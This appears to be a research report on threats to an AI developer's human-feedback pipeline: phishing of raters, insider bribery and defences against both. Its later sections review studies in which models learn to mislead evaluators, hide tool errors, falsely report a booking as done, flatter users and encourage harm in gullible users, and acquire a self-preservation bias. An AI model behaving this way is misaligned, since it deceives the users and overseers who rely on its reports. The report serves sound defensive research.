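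A phishing-resistant login protects reviewers by checking the site's address automatically. When a reviewer registers a hardware key or a passkey, her device creates two linked cryptographic keys, keeps the private one and gives the public one to the site. At each login, the site sends a random challenge for the device to sign with the private key. The browser supplies the page's address, and the device signs only if that address matches the site where she registered. A look-alike page has a different address, so the attacker gets nothing he can reuse, even if the reviewer is fooled.

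None of the three field trials tested this kind of login, so the case for it here rests on how it works and not on a measured drop in break-ins. The design is very strong against fake login pages, but attackers have several ways around it:

- Malware on the reviewer's computer can copy the session token after a genuine login. Help Net Security reports a busy market in stolen tokens and passwords. Software like SugarGh0st, which controls the whole machine, could also act while the reviewer is logged in.
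- In device-code phishing, which TechRadar's November campaign used, the attacker starts a login on his own device and persuades the victim to approve it by entering a code on the genuine site. The address is correct, so the key works normally.
- An attacker may avoid the key by choosing a weaker backup method, such as a text message, or by persuading the help desk to reset the account.

The developer can make each of these attacks harder. It can switch off device-code logins and weak backup methods, give everyone a spare security key, and have the help desk call people back on a known number before resetting anything. Short sessions limit how long a stolen token is useful. For the most important decisions, the review tool can require reviewers to use their security key again, so that an attacker with only a stolen token can't approve a model.

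### Filters, warnings and fast reports

Email filters stop some phishing attacks before anyone has to decide how to respond, as they did at OpenAI. Czybik and colleagues switched off the university's spam filter for their messages, so their click rates apply only to emails that reach the inbox. A filter would block some of a real attacker's emails.

For borderline emails, a simple warning works well. Lain and colleagues added a banner to some employees' simulated phishing emails, telling them to be careful because the message looked suspicious. Employees who saw a short banner clicked 1,427 times, 64% less than the 3,964 clicks from a similar number of employees who saw no banner. Listing the reasons for suspicion made no significant further difference. But the company put these banners only on its own test emails, so some employees may have learned that a banner meant a test. In ordinary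 use, banners would also appear on harmless messages and might lose some of their effect.

Email filters and banners don't stop phishing by phone or chat. Verizon describes attackers who flood an employee's inbox with spam, then pose as the help desk on Microsoft Teams and offer to fix the problem if the employee shares their screen. A vendor that manages hundreds of contractors by chat should expect similar attacks, and could block strangers from messaging them.

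Reports from staff can cover some of these gaps. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails. About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email, and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months, and 68% of their reports were correct. Software sorted most of the reports, so IT staff had about 1.5 emails a day to check by hand for a group of over 21,000 people. At the financial technology firm, the median report took 21 minutes, and the first report came before the first click for 9 of 17 lures. In those cases the firm typically had about half an hour to act, so Rozema and Davis suggest an automatic response.

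Reporting works best against attacks on many people at once. Suppose each recipient has a 9.6% chance of reporting a lure, as at that firm, and 35% of reports arrive within half an hour. If the lure goes to all 50 reviewers, there is about an 82% chance that at least one report arrives by then. If it goes to only eight people, roughly the scale of the SugarGh0st campaign, the chance is about 24%. A report is only useful if someone acts on it, which for reviewers and raters means deleting the message from other inboxes, ending the sessions of anyone who clicked, and holding their recent approvals and labels until somebody has checked them.

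### Contractors on their own computers

A developer can give 50 safety reviewers company laptops, filtered email and hardware keys, but it has much less control over 500 raters who work from home on their own machines.

| Defence | Evidence | Practical for contractors? |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing-resistant login | Strong by design against fake login pages | Yes |
| Email warnings | 64% fewer clicks in one large trial | Only on accounts that the vendor runs |
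| Fast reporting | First reports often arrive within minutes | Yes, with a button on the platform |
| Company-managed devices | No trial result, but they reveal attacks that would otherwise go unseen | Rarely, because of cost |
| Least access | No trial result, but it limits the damage directly | Yes |
| Training | Results range from slightly helpful to harmful | Yes, but it adds little |

Logins are the best place to start. A passkey on a rater's own phone requires no new hardware. The developer could instead send two hardware keys to each of the 500 raters. At an assumed $30 per key, these would cost $30,000, nearly a quarter of the $130,000 it spends on labels. The same keys for the 50 reviewers would cost only $3,000.

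Managed devices are harder to justify for short contracts. Verizon notes that its data on phishing by text message comes only from company-managed phones, and that employers may not see attacks on private ones. Some vendors already install monitoring software, but it can be intrusive and doesn't make an infected computer safe. A cheaper compromise is a remote workspace that the rater opens in a browser. It keeps files off her computer, but malware there could still record the screen or take over the session.

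Least access means giving each account only what its owner needs for the current task. The platform can enforce this whatever computer the rater uses. A rater should see only her own tasks and their guidelines, and should not be able to change labels after submitting them. A daily limit on labels would stop someone who stole her account from completing all her remaining tasks in one night. These measures fit the advice of Czybik's team, as summarised by their institute, BIFOLD, to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to limit the damage.

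The developer also has to check that its vendor does all this. Only 23% of the outside suppliers in Verizon's data had completely fixed missing or badly configured second-factor logins on their cloud accounts. A contract could require phishing-resistant logins for project managers first, since a single manager's account can reach every rater, and then for everyone else. It could also require the vendor to close accounts on the day a project ends. Projects like Katya's can finish within days, and the owner of an unused account is unlikely to notice a stranger logging in.

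## Bribed, coerced and planted workers

Phishing defences don't help against insiders, who misuse legitimate access. Insiders may be bribed, coerced or planted, and a defence that deters one kind may have no effect on another.

### Recruited, coerced, planted or aggrieved

A recruited worker already has the job when an outsider offers her money. *Criminal recruiters want people on your payroll* (Pogorelec, 2026) summarises research on this trade by Intel 471, a security vendor that monitors criminal forums. Recruiters advertise openly, pay brokers for introductions, or cultivate an employee over time. They offer a fee per action or a share of the proceeds, and some propose escrow or staged payments because neither side trusts the other. A worker may refuse such an offer if she expects to get caught.

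A coerced worker acts under threat, and she may fear that threat more than losing her job. Verizon warns that blackmail has become easier and cites data from NetClean, another vendor, on almost 270,000 work computers. About 1 in 500 employees had opened seriously compromising material, such as extremist or exploitative content, on a work device. At that rate, the hypothetical developer's 550 raters and reviewers would include about one such person. The figure counts employees who could be blackmailed, whether or not anyone has done so.

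An impostor gets the job under a false identity. The best-known examples are North Korean IT workers, who apply for remote jobs with stolen identities while accomplices in the country where they claim to live look after their company laptops. Pogorelec also describes criminals who try to recruit people to apply for jobs at a chosen company and misuse their access once they start. A planted worker who applied under her own name would pass an identity check that might expose an impostor.

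Other workers act alone, out of anger or conviction. Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005), in *Insider Threat Study*, examined 49 cases of computer sabotage for the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme. Most followed a bad experience at work that prompted the sabotage, such as a dismissal or a dispute, and fewer than half of the saboteurs still had authorised access at the time. The study covers only old cases that were discovered, so it can't show how often angry employees do harm. In a labelling pipeline, an aggrieved rater might falsify her last batch of labels after hearing that a project was ending, and a rater with strong political convictions might favour her cause in every relevant comparison. A reviewer who openly refuses to approve a model is doing her job, and a developer that treated her as an insider threat would discourage the objections it employs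 her to make.

### How often it happens

Nobody appears to have published a rate of bribery or coercion among raters or safety reviewers. The available figures come from other workforces and measure different things.

The most alarming figure is probably the least informative. Cifas' *One in eight workers (13%) admit to selling company logins* (2026) presents a survey of 2,000 UK employees by a fraud-prevention non-profit. In fact, the 13% had either sold their login to a former colleague in the past 12 months or knew someone who had, so the title is wrong. One seller can produce many yes answers if colleagues hear about the sale. Suppose that each respondent would know about any sale by 20 colleagues as well as her own, and that people sell independently of one another. If p is the share of people who sell, then

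1 − (1 − p)^21 = 0.13

which gives p ≈ 0.7%. With 10 colleagues instead of 20, p would be about 1.3%. Selling a login to an ex-colleague is also not the same as taking a criminal's bribe. And 81% of business owners called such sales justifiable, compared with 13% of all respondents, which suggests that the group was very small or that some people misread the question.

Intel 471's counts are much lower. Help Net Security reports that the company found 41 insider-related posts in 2025. Of these, 19 sought an insider, 14 claimed to have one, six claimed insider access or data, and two came from people who said they were insiders. A later Intel 471 study covered 85 records, 45 of them about recruitment. Much of the trade happens in private channels, so the true volume is probably higher, although some of the visible posts could be scams. Neither count measures how many employees accepted an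 offer.

Privilege misuse, Verizon's term for insiders deliberately abusing their access, accounted for 766 of the 22,625 actual breaches it examined, or 3.4%. The share peaked at nearly 8% in the 2024 report, though Verizon says some of the change may come from changes in who contributes data. The motive was money in 33% of cases and convenience, such as emailing files home to keep working on them, in 60%. If those shares apply to all 766, insiders who wanted money caused about 250 breaches, or 1% of the total. However, Verizon counts only confirmed disclosures of data as breaches, so these figures would leave out a rater who falsified labels or a reviewer who took a bribe to approve a dangerous model.

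Verizon roughly estimates that there are 3,000 to 5,000 North Korean IT workers, based on about 15,000 possibly stolen identities and its judgment that a typical worker uses three to five at a time. Most seemed to be after wages, and Verizon could not substantiate suggestions that they help state hackers get in. Some were among their employers' best new recruits. An impostor who only wants wages has good reason to label accurately, so quality checks might never flag him. He would still have access to an unreleased model under a false identity, and the government he works for could later ask him for something else.

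### The closest known cases

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support workers to copy customer data. The criminals used the data to pose as Coinbase and trick customers, then demanded $20 million from the company for their silence. Coinbase refused, offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to arrests, and estimated its costs at $180 million to $400 million. Months before the demand, its monitoring had detected some of the workers opening records they didn't need, and it had dismissed them. Reuters reported that one worker at an outsourcing company in India had photographed her screen with her own phone. Much like raters, these workers were far from head office and could see sensitive material, but they were bribed to leak information rather than to change their judgments.

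Criminals also pay insiders for their judgments. TrendAI's *What Cybercriminals Look For in Corporate Insiders*, a security vendor's study of two years of underground trade, found that the most valuable insiders are those who can approve transactions, restore accounts or bypass fraud checks. In shipping, a worker who records a false "Delivered" scan can release a payment because buyers, sellers and marketplaces all treat the scan as true. A false label would cause harm in a similar way, because the training software treats it as a real preference.

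TrendAI predicts that the AI sector will be the next high-value target. Its forecast mainly concerns employees who could steal model weights or training data. Technology was the second most common industry in the leads Intel 471 analysed, with 17 against 19 for transport, but the technology category is much broader than AI developers.

The best-known insider case at an AI developer is the arrest of an OpenAI engineer in October 2026, and much of it remains unproven. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company found a recording device plugged into the back of a conference room television. Security footage showed the engineer near the room, which he was not authorized to use, about six times in September. OpenAI then installed a camera there, which filmed him checking behind the television. The company says it has no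 indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reports that he worked on the product team and has pleaded not guilty to the only charge, intercepting oral communications.

Nobody has shown that he was working for anyone else. Prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for the engineer's wife and son to leave the country the day after his arrest (Ortutay and Marcelo, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, 2026). His lawyers say the official is a relative by marriage and that the family had planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. In November the judge ordered his release on bail, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." The complaint doesn't allege spying (AFP, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). An earlier indictment accused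 a Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working for two Chinese companies (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*). Neither case concerns a rater or a safety reviewer.

Of the cases in this section, the trade in rater accounts involves labelling most directly. Business Insider reported in 2025 that people were openly buying, selling and renting contractor accounts for AI-training platforms in Facebook groups. Most buyers probably want work they can't get under their own names, perhaps because they live in an excluded country or failed the entry test. There seems to be no public evidence that a buyer has deliberately slanted labels. But an attacker who needs 25 raters could buy 25 accounts that have already passed the vendor's vetting, which would be less risky than bribing strangers.

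### Whether low pay raises the risk

A simple model suggests that it does. A purely selfish worker accepts a bribe B if

B > q × L

where q is the chance of getting caught and L is what she would then lose. A rater with a 10% chance of getting caught, who would lose only her $260 job, would accept anything above $26. A reviewer who would lose a year's salary of, say, $200,000 would want more than $20,000. In this model, job security matters at least as much as the hourly rate. If the vendor promised the rater ten more jobs of the same size, L would rise to $2,860 and her price to $286.

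Real people are more honest and more varied than this model predicts. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) varied how closely a company checked the work of its call-centre employees. Some employees cheated more when checks became rarer, as the model predicts, but many did not. Whether they did was related to how well they thought the company treated them.

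*The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption in the City of Buenos Aires* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) reports that the prices public hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by 15% in the first nine months of the crackdown. Higher wages made no difference while auditing was most intense, but they were associated with lower prices once it had eased to a moderate level. If raters behave like hospital buyers, better pay would help most in a pipeline that checks only some of the work.

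Low pay can't be the whole explanation. In the Cifas survey, 43% of top executives thought selling logins was justifiable, a far higher share than among employees in general. If the charge against the OpenAI engineer is true, he acted despite having about $1 million in an investment account. Short, insecure contracts probably make raters cheaper to bribe, but nobody seems to have measured whether they make raters more likely to accept a bribe.

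### Screening 500 raters

A developer might hope to find corrupt workers with background checks, or with software that looks for suspicious behaviour. Suppose that 2 of the 500 raters are corrupt, and that a screen catches 80% of corrupt raters and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average, it would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt raters | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
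| Honest raters | 24.9 | 473.1 | 498 |
| All raters | 26.5 | 473.5 | 500 |

Only about 6% of the roughly 27 flags are correct (1.6/26.5). If the developer dismissed everyone flagged, it would lose about 25 honest raters and still have a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²) of keeping at least one corrupt one. For half of the flags to be correct, the screen would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.3% of honest raters. All these accuracy figures are invented, and published ones for raters don't seem to exist.

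A flag can still justify a closer look. If a second check of the same quality examined only the flagged raters, it would flag about 1.3 corrupt and 1.2 honest ones, so roughly half of the remaining suspects would be corrupt. That assumes the two checks' errors are independent, which they won't be if both rely on the same clue, such as an unusual home address. Background checks also tend to pass anyone with a clean record, including people who have never taken a bribe before and impostors who have stolen a respectable person's identity.

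### Comparing the defences

A screen will miss some corrupt workers and wrongly flag many honest ones, so the developer also needs defences that don't depend on knowing who is corrupt.

| Defence | Evidence | Main cost | How collusion defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | No measured effect on corruption | Sensitive data to store | The real owner passes the check for the buyer |
| Least access | No trial, but it limits damage by design | Setup work and delays | Several workers pool what each can see |
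| Two random approvers | Mixed: good in theory, poor in one experiment | Twice the reviewing time | Both take part, or someone rigs the draw |
| Rotation | Fewer bribes in one experiment | Lost expertise | A broker recruits the whole team |
| Logging | Caught some of Coinbase's workers | Staff to read the logs | The person who reads them takes part |
| Safe reporting | No trial | Low | The report reaches a manager in the scheme |
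| Fair treatment | Studies of other workplaces | $13,000 for a 10% pay rise | People who joined in order to do harm ignore it |
| Surveillance | No good evidence that it prevents corruption | Stress and lost privacy | Workers conspire on devices nobody monitors |

**Identity checks.** Verizon advises employers to verify identity at several points during hiring. For raters, later checks also matter, because an account can change hands after its owner has passed. If the platform has a 10% chance of requiring a live video check in any given week, someone who buys an account at the start of a six-week project has a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of facing one. An owner who rents out her account could appear on camera herself, so the platform should also look for accounts that share a device or a bank account. The vendor has to protect the face images and identity documents collected in these checks from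 theft.

Giving workers only the access they need limits what a bribed worker can leak, but employees tend to accumulate access over the years, and companies rarely review it. Help Net Security describes a criminal who claimed to have bribed one employee of an Indian company for access to an account with more than 2.3 million customer records. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that, after the OpenAI arrest, researchers called for AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly. In the hypothetical pipeline, a rater who sees only her own tasks can leak 0.2% of the comparisons, and twenty-five raters who pool their tasks could leak 5%.

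Requiring two reviewers to approve a decision helps protect against bribery where a single bribe could do the most harm, provided that nobody can choose the pair. Suppose 2 of the 50 reviewers are corrupt. If software assigns a risky model to one reviewer at random, there is a 4% chance that the reviewer is corrupt. If it assigns two, the chance that both are corrupt is 1 in 1,225 (2/50 × 1/49). But if the first reviewer can pick the second, the risk returns to 4%, because a corrupt reviewer can pick the other corrupt one. If the team that built the model picks both, it can choose the two corrupt reviewers. The team should not get a new pair after a rejection either, because 100 draws would give it about an 8% chance of getting both corrupt reviewers.

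Requiring two reviewers may protect less than this arithmetic suggests. *Bringing the Four-Eyes Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) reports an experiment that found more corruption when two people decided together than when one person decided alone. The pairs could exchange messages, and the profit motive tended to prevail in their discussions. Reviewers should therefore decide separately, before either knows who the other is. Because a second reviewer doubles the work, the requirement suits model releases, closed incidents and changes to raters' instructions better than routine flags.

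Rotating staff makes a bribe worth less, because the person who took it may not handle the next case. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy* (Abbink, 2004), participants played officials and the people who might bribe them. Changing the pairs every round significantly reduced both the bribes and the bad decisions that resulted. Random assignment already rotates raters, so rotation is more useful for the vendor's project managers, who might otherwise supervise the same raters for months. Rotating safety reviewers has a drawback, because someone who has followed one model for a long time is more likely to notice when it behaves oddly.

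**Logging.** A log can tie every label, approval and change of instructions to an account. The developer should store it where neither reviewers nor their managers can edit it. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of people with sensitive access when they resign or lose their jobs, and says this has caught many breaches. With contractors, software would have to do most of this review, because projects end every few weeks. A log can't record a phone pointed at the screen.

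**Surveillance.** Some vendors install software that monitors workers more closely than a log does. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) found no evidence that electronic monitoring improves performance, and found that it slightly increases stress. The paper covered ordinary work, not corruption. But if constant monitoring makes raters feel badly treated, the call-centre experiment suggests that some could cheat more when they think nobody is checking. OpenAI's camera was a more limited measure, since the company put it in one room after finding a device there.

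An attacker who wants to bribe several raters has to approach many more, and anyone who refuses could report him. If he needs five and one person in ten accepts, he has to approach about 50 people, and 45 of them will refuse. If each of those 45 has a 5% chance of reporting the offer, there is a 90% chance that the developer hears about it. If half of the people he approaches accept, only five refuse and the chance drops to 23%. These rates are guesses, but the example suggests that a safe reporting channel could be one of the cheapest defences against mass bribery. It would do much less against an attacker who needs only one reviewer.

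Workers should report approaches directly to the developer, because a vendor's manager might be part of the scheme or might fear losing the contract. A small reward could encourage reports, but a large one might tempt people to invent approaches. A coerced worker instead needs an assurance that she can admit an embarrassing secret without losing her job.

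## Model outputs that mislead honest raters

Even if a developer keeps out every phisher and bribed worker, honest raters can still give misleading labels because they reward what looks right to them. The reward model learns their mistakes along with their good judgments, and training then moves the language model towards whatever scores well. This can happen without an attacker or any intent by the model to deceive.

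Suppose raters approve every correct answer, 30% of plainly written wrong answers, and 60% of wrong answers that include confident quotations. Adding quotations doubles a wrong answer's chance of approval, but correct answers are always approved, so training should favour them if the model can often produce them. If the question is too hard, or the model lacks the information to answer it, the model can raise its approval rate only by making its wrong answers more convincing. Researchers disagree about how often real training resembles this second case.

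### What raters cannot see

Even a careful rater can misjudge work when she sees only part of it. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands while the rater reads only a short log. Lang, Foote and colleagues analysed this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). They assumed a rater who knows what she wants and makes only random errors, but sees an incomplete record. She forms a belief about what probably happened and scores the record at the average value she would expect given that belief. Ordinary RLHF treats that score as the true value, so it trains the AI to produce work that looks as valuable as possible to her.

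Lang and colleagues define two errors, where G is the true value of a piece of work and G_obs is its value as it appears to the rater:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

They use these errors to compare a trained model with a reference model. The trained model shows deceptive inflation if its work looks better on average than the reference model's and raters overestimate it by more. It shows overjustification if raters underestimate its work by less than the reference model's, but making a good impression has left the work worse than the reference model's.

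Their examples involve an agent that installs software while the rater reads the log. The values below are invented.

| What happens | True value | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Installation fails and the log shows the error | −5 | −5 |
| Installation fails and the agent hides the error | −6 | −1.2 |
| Installation succeeds and the log stays silent | 6 | 3 |
| Installation succeeds and the agent prints a long log | 5 | 5 |

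The first two rows show deceptive inflation. When the log doesn't mention the program, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that the agent never tried to install it (worth 0) and a 20% chance that it failed and hid the error (worth −6), so she scores the work at −1.2. Hiding the error is worse for the user, who doesn't know that anything is broken, yet it scores almost four points higher than showing it. Hiding it would score lower only if the rater were more than 5/6 (about 83%) sure that a log with no mention of the program meant a hidden failure.

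The last two rows illustrate overjustification. They use a different program, whose log is normally empty after a success. The rater thinks success and no attempt are equally likely, so she gives an empty log 3 points. A long log wastes her time, which lowers the true value to 5, but it removes her doubt, so she gives it the full 5.

Lang and colleagues compared the model that raters would score highest with the model that is truly best. They proved that if the first scores higher but is worse, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to the best model, provided that the same work always produces the same record. The gap between a model's apparent and true value equals the raters' average overestimation of its work minus their average underestimation. This gap is larger for the highest-scoring model than for the best one, so raters must overestimate its work more,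 underestimate it less, or both. The same reasoning applies to direct preference optimization. The theorem also assumes a single idealised rater and unlimited comparisons, and it doesn't predict how large either failure would be in a real pipeline.

### An experiment with paid evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is the best-known attempt to measure the effect on people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small open models on two tasks and paid people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF, without telling them which were which.

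In the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was correct. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct judgments. Wen and colleagues ran the reading task with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general votes from Chatbot Arena.

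| Task and reward model | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, counted only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Approval rose in all three set-ups, while the share of correct outputs barely increased. After training with the task-specific reward model, evaluators judged outputs less accurately than they would have by guessing at random.

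The evaluators seem to have stayed careful. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, although the programming result comes from only ten people.

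After training, the model's wrong outputs were harder to catch. Its arguments for wrong answers had sometimes contradicted themselves or included irrelevant quotations, but they became more consistent, and their invented evidence became more convincing. Wrong programs became more tangled, which pushed evaluators to rely on tests instead of reading the code. One of these programs passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests but every test that its evaluator wrote.

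### The dispute over that experiment

Wen and colleagues described their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and disagreed. They found that the training code shortened the reading passages before giving them to the model. By their estimate, which relied on GPT-4o's judgment, about 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, without the story, so it couldn't reward answers for being correct.

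Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70%. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

They also tried the new model and prompts with the old, shortened passages. Accuracy again stayed close to chance, so access to the story probably explains most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell, disappeared even with the short passages. This suggests the pattern also depended on the older model or its prompts.

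This was one of the three set-ups. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study. Their corrected model still answered more than a quarter of the questions wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing those answers are. They didn't retrain the programming model either, although they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the task descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

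In their reply, Wen and colleagues said that they had made the reward model's supervision weak on purpose, because real people with little time cannot check a long article either. They added that training software commonly truncates text, and that they had never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. They defended the word "unintended" but accepted that people could reasonably define it differently.

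The critique does not undermine the measurements of the evaluators. The 45 people who judged the outputs accepted more wrong ones after training, whatever caused the change. The evidence that ordinary, well-run RLHF has this effect is much weaker. The reading experiment is better understood as a test of cases where neither the model nor its grader has the information needed to be right. This could happen in practice, such as when raters compare summaries of a report they have no time to open. The programming result may be stronger, but its reward was a proxy for human judgment that gave a program a score of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests.

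Chandna and colleagues question the size of the effect in this experiment, but they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter, Fluri and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that many studies of deception and sycophancy use unclear concepts and fragile datasets, and so overinterpret what models do.

The dispute suggests that before blaming raters for rewarding convincing nonsense, a developer should run an inexpensive check to confirm that the model, the raters and the reward model all receive the complete prompt and source material.

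### Training on users' approval

Sycophancy, the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false, is a simpler way for approval to diverge from quality. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people in existing preference datasets were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's views.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic. In the ideal version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the drift penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The model agrees with false beliefs more often if agreeing answers have a higher average multiplier than corrections. When β is large enough that training changes the model only slightly, this means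 agreeing answers have a higher average reward.

With stronger training, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose half of a model's answers correct the user, and all of these score 1. The other half agree with the user, and of these 90% score 0 and 10% score 5, for an average of 0.5. With β = 10, the average multiplier is 1.11 for corrections and 1.06 for agreement, so agreement becomes slightly less common. With stronger training (β = 1), the multipliers are 2.7 and 15.7, and agreement rises from 50% to about 85% of answers. A developer who compared only average rewards would expect agreement to fall.

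Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn poor ratings. After training, the model sometimes claimed that the booking had succeeded, and sometimes discouraged the user from travelling. This resembles Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden installation error, but it arose in an experiment with a language model.

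In another scenario, users described problems such as drug use to a model acting as a therapist. Only 2% of them would reward the model for encouraging the harmful behaviour, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the model. After training, the model encouraged the behaviour in those users and behaved properly with the rest. Because those users were only 2% of the total, the change could move an overall average by at most 2 percentage points. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

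Nobody knows how often real users would give such ratings, and the researchers call some of their scenarios unrealistic. But in the booking scenario, any user who can't see the error might thank the model for a booking that doesn't exist, even if they aren't unusually gullible.

The clearest case from a real product came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier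 statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

User approval misled OpenAI again when it was deciding whether to release the update. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and none of the company's release checks tested for sycophancy. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update. Afterwards it promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the numbers look good.

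This case is better evidence than the simulations that user ratings can cause harm at scale, though OpenAI never published an experiment that isolated their effect. It doesn't show that paid raters would have caused the same problem, because the two groups differ in several ways:

- A chat model usually knows something about the user it is talking to, such as her opinions or worries. It normally knows nothing about the rater who will later judge its answer. Williams and colleagues point out that training on raters' labels can therefore exploit only weaknesses that many raters share. The exception is a rater who chats with the model herself.
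- A user is judging advice about her own life, and agreement may simply feel good. A rater who reads somebody else's conversation has less reason to enjoy the flattery.
- Raters have guidelines, and the developer can test them with gold questions. Users rate whatever they like, often before they find out whether the advice worked.

Raters have one disadvantage, since a user may know facts about her own situation that no rater could check. A developer could reasonably use users' thumbs-down ratings to find problems, then have better-informed raters decide what the model should learn from them.

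### Biases that travel with quality

Raters can also reinforce unwanted behavior without making any mistake, because a label doesn't record why the rater preferred an answer. In the experiment by Hahm and colleagues described earlier, training therefore strengthened a bias that the better answers also contained. They call this alignment tampering because the model being trained wrote the answers that skewed its own labels.

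Suppose a model's answers that mention a certain brand are also its most helpful ones, and they win 80% of comparisons against its other answers. If the reward model gives every answer of the first kind one score and every answer of the second kind another, the Bradley-Terry formula sets the gap between the scores at

ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39

Training then multiplies the odds of a branded answer by exp(1.39/β). If 20% of answers mention the brand before training, the odds start at 1 to 4. With β = 1, the share rises to 50%. With β = 0.5, it rises to 80%, and with β = 0.1, almost every answer mentions the brand, even though the raters only wanted helpful answers.

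Hahm and colleagues rigged a model to link quality with bias when a prompt contained the words "can you". About half of its answers to these prompts were good and kept mentioning "AI", while the rest were deliberately unhelpful or harmful and did not mention it. GPT-4.1 stood in for the raters and ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. Training on these rankings, with either a reward model or direct preference optimization, raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 0.194 to 1.0. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers, with no further training of the language model, raised it from 0.20 to 0.60. The same selection method amplified nine other biases, including sexism, praise for Tesla and a drive for self-preservation.

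When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 pairs of answers with similar content, it chose the one without the keyword "AI" 79% of the time. Yet the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher in 77% of such pairs. Twenty people then repeated the ranking task for 1,000 prompts, choosing a best and a worst answer for each. When exactly one of those two answers contained "AI", that answer was the best one about 96% of the time, so the result doesn't depend on an AI judge.

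The quality gap in this experiment was extreme, but when the biased answers were only slightly better, selecting from 16 answers still raised their share from 11% to 33%. When biased and unbiased answers were about equally good, the share didn't rise. Hahm and colleagues also used a reward model based on the biased dataset to train two ordinary models, without the built-in link. These models' bias rates rose much less, from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other.

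It is an open question whether links this strong arise in normal training, but an attacker could try to create one on purpose. When the researchers mixed biased pairs into an ordinary dataset, a 5% share amplified the bias about as much as in the main experiment. That share would be 5,000 comparisons in the hypothetical pipeline, similar to several of the poisoning attacks described earlier, except that every label could be honest.

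Hahm and colleagues propose detecting the problem by checking whether answers fall into two distinct groups. For each prompt, the developer samples 512 answers, records a language model's internal numerical representation of each one, and tests whether the high-scoring and low-scoring answers form separate clusters. At a strict threshold, the test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the rigged model and only 2 for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts was "can you", so the method might also reveal the trigger.

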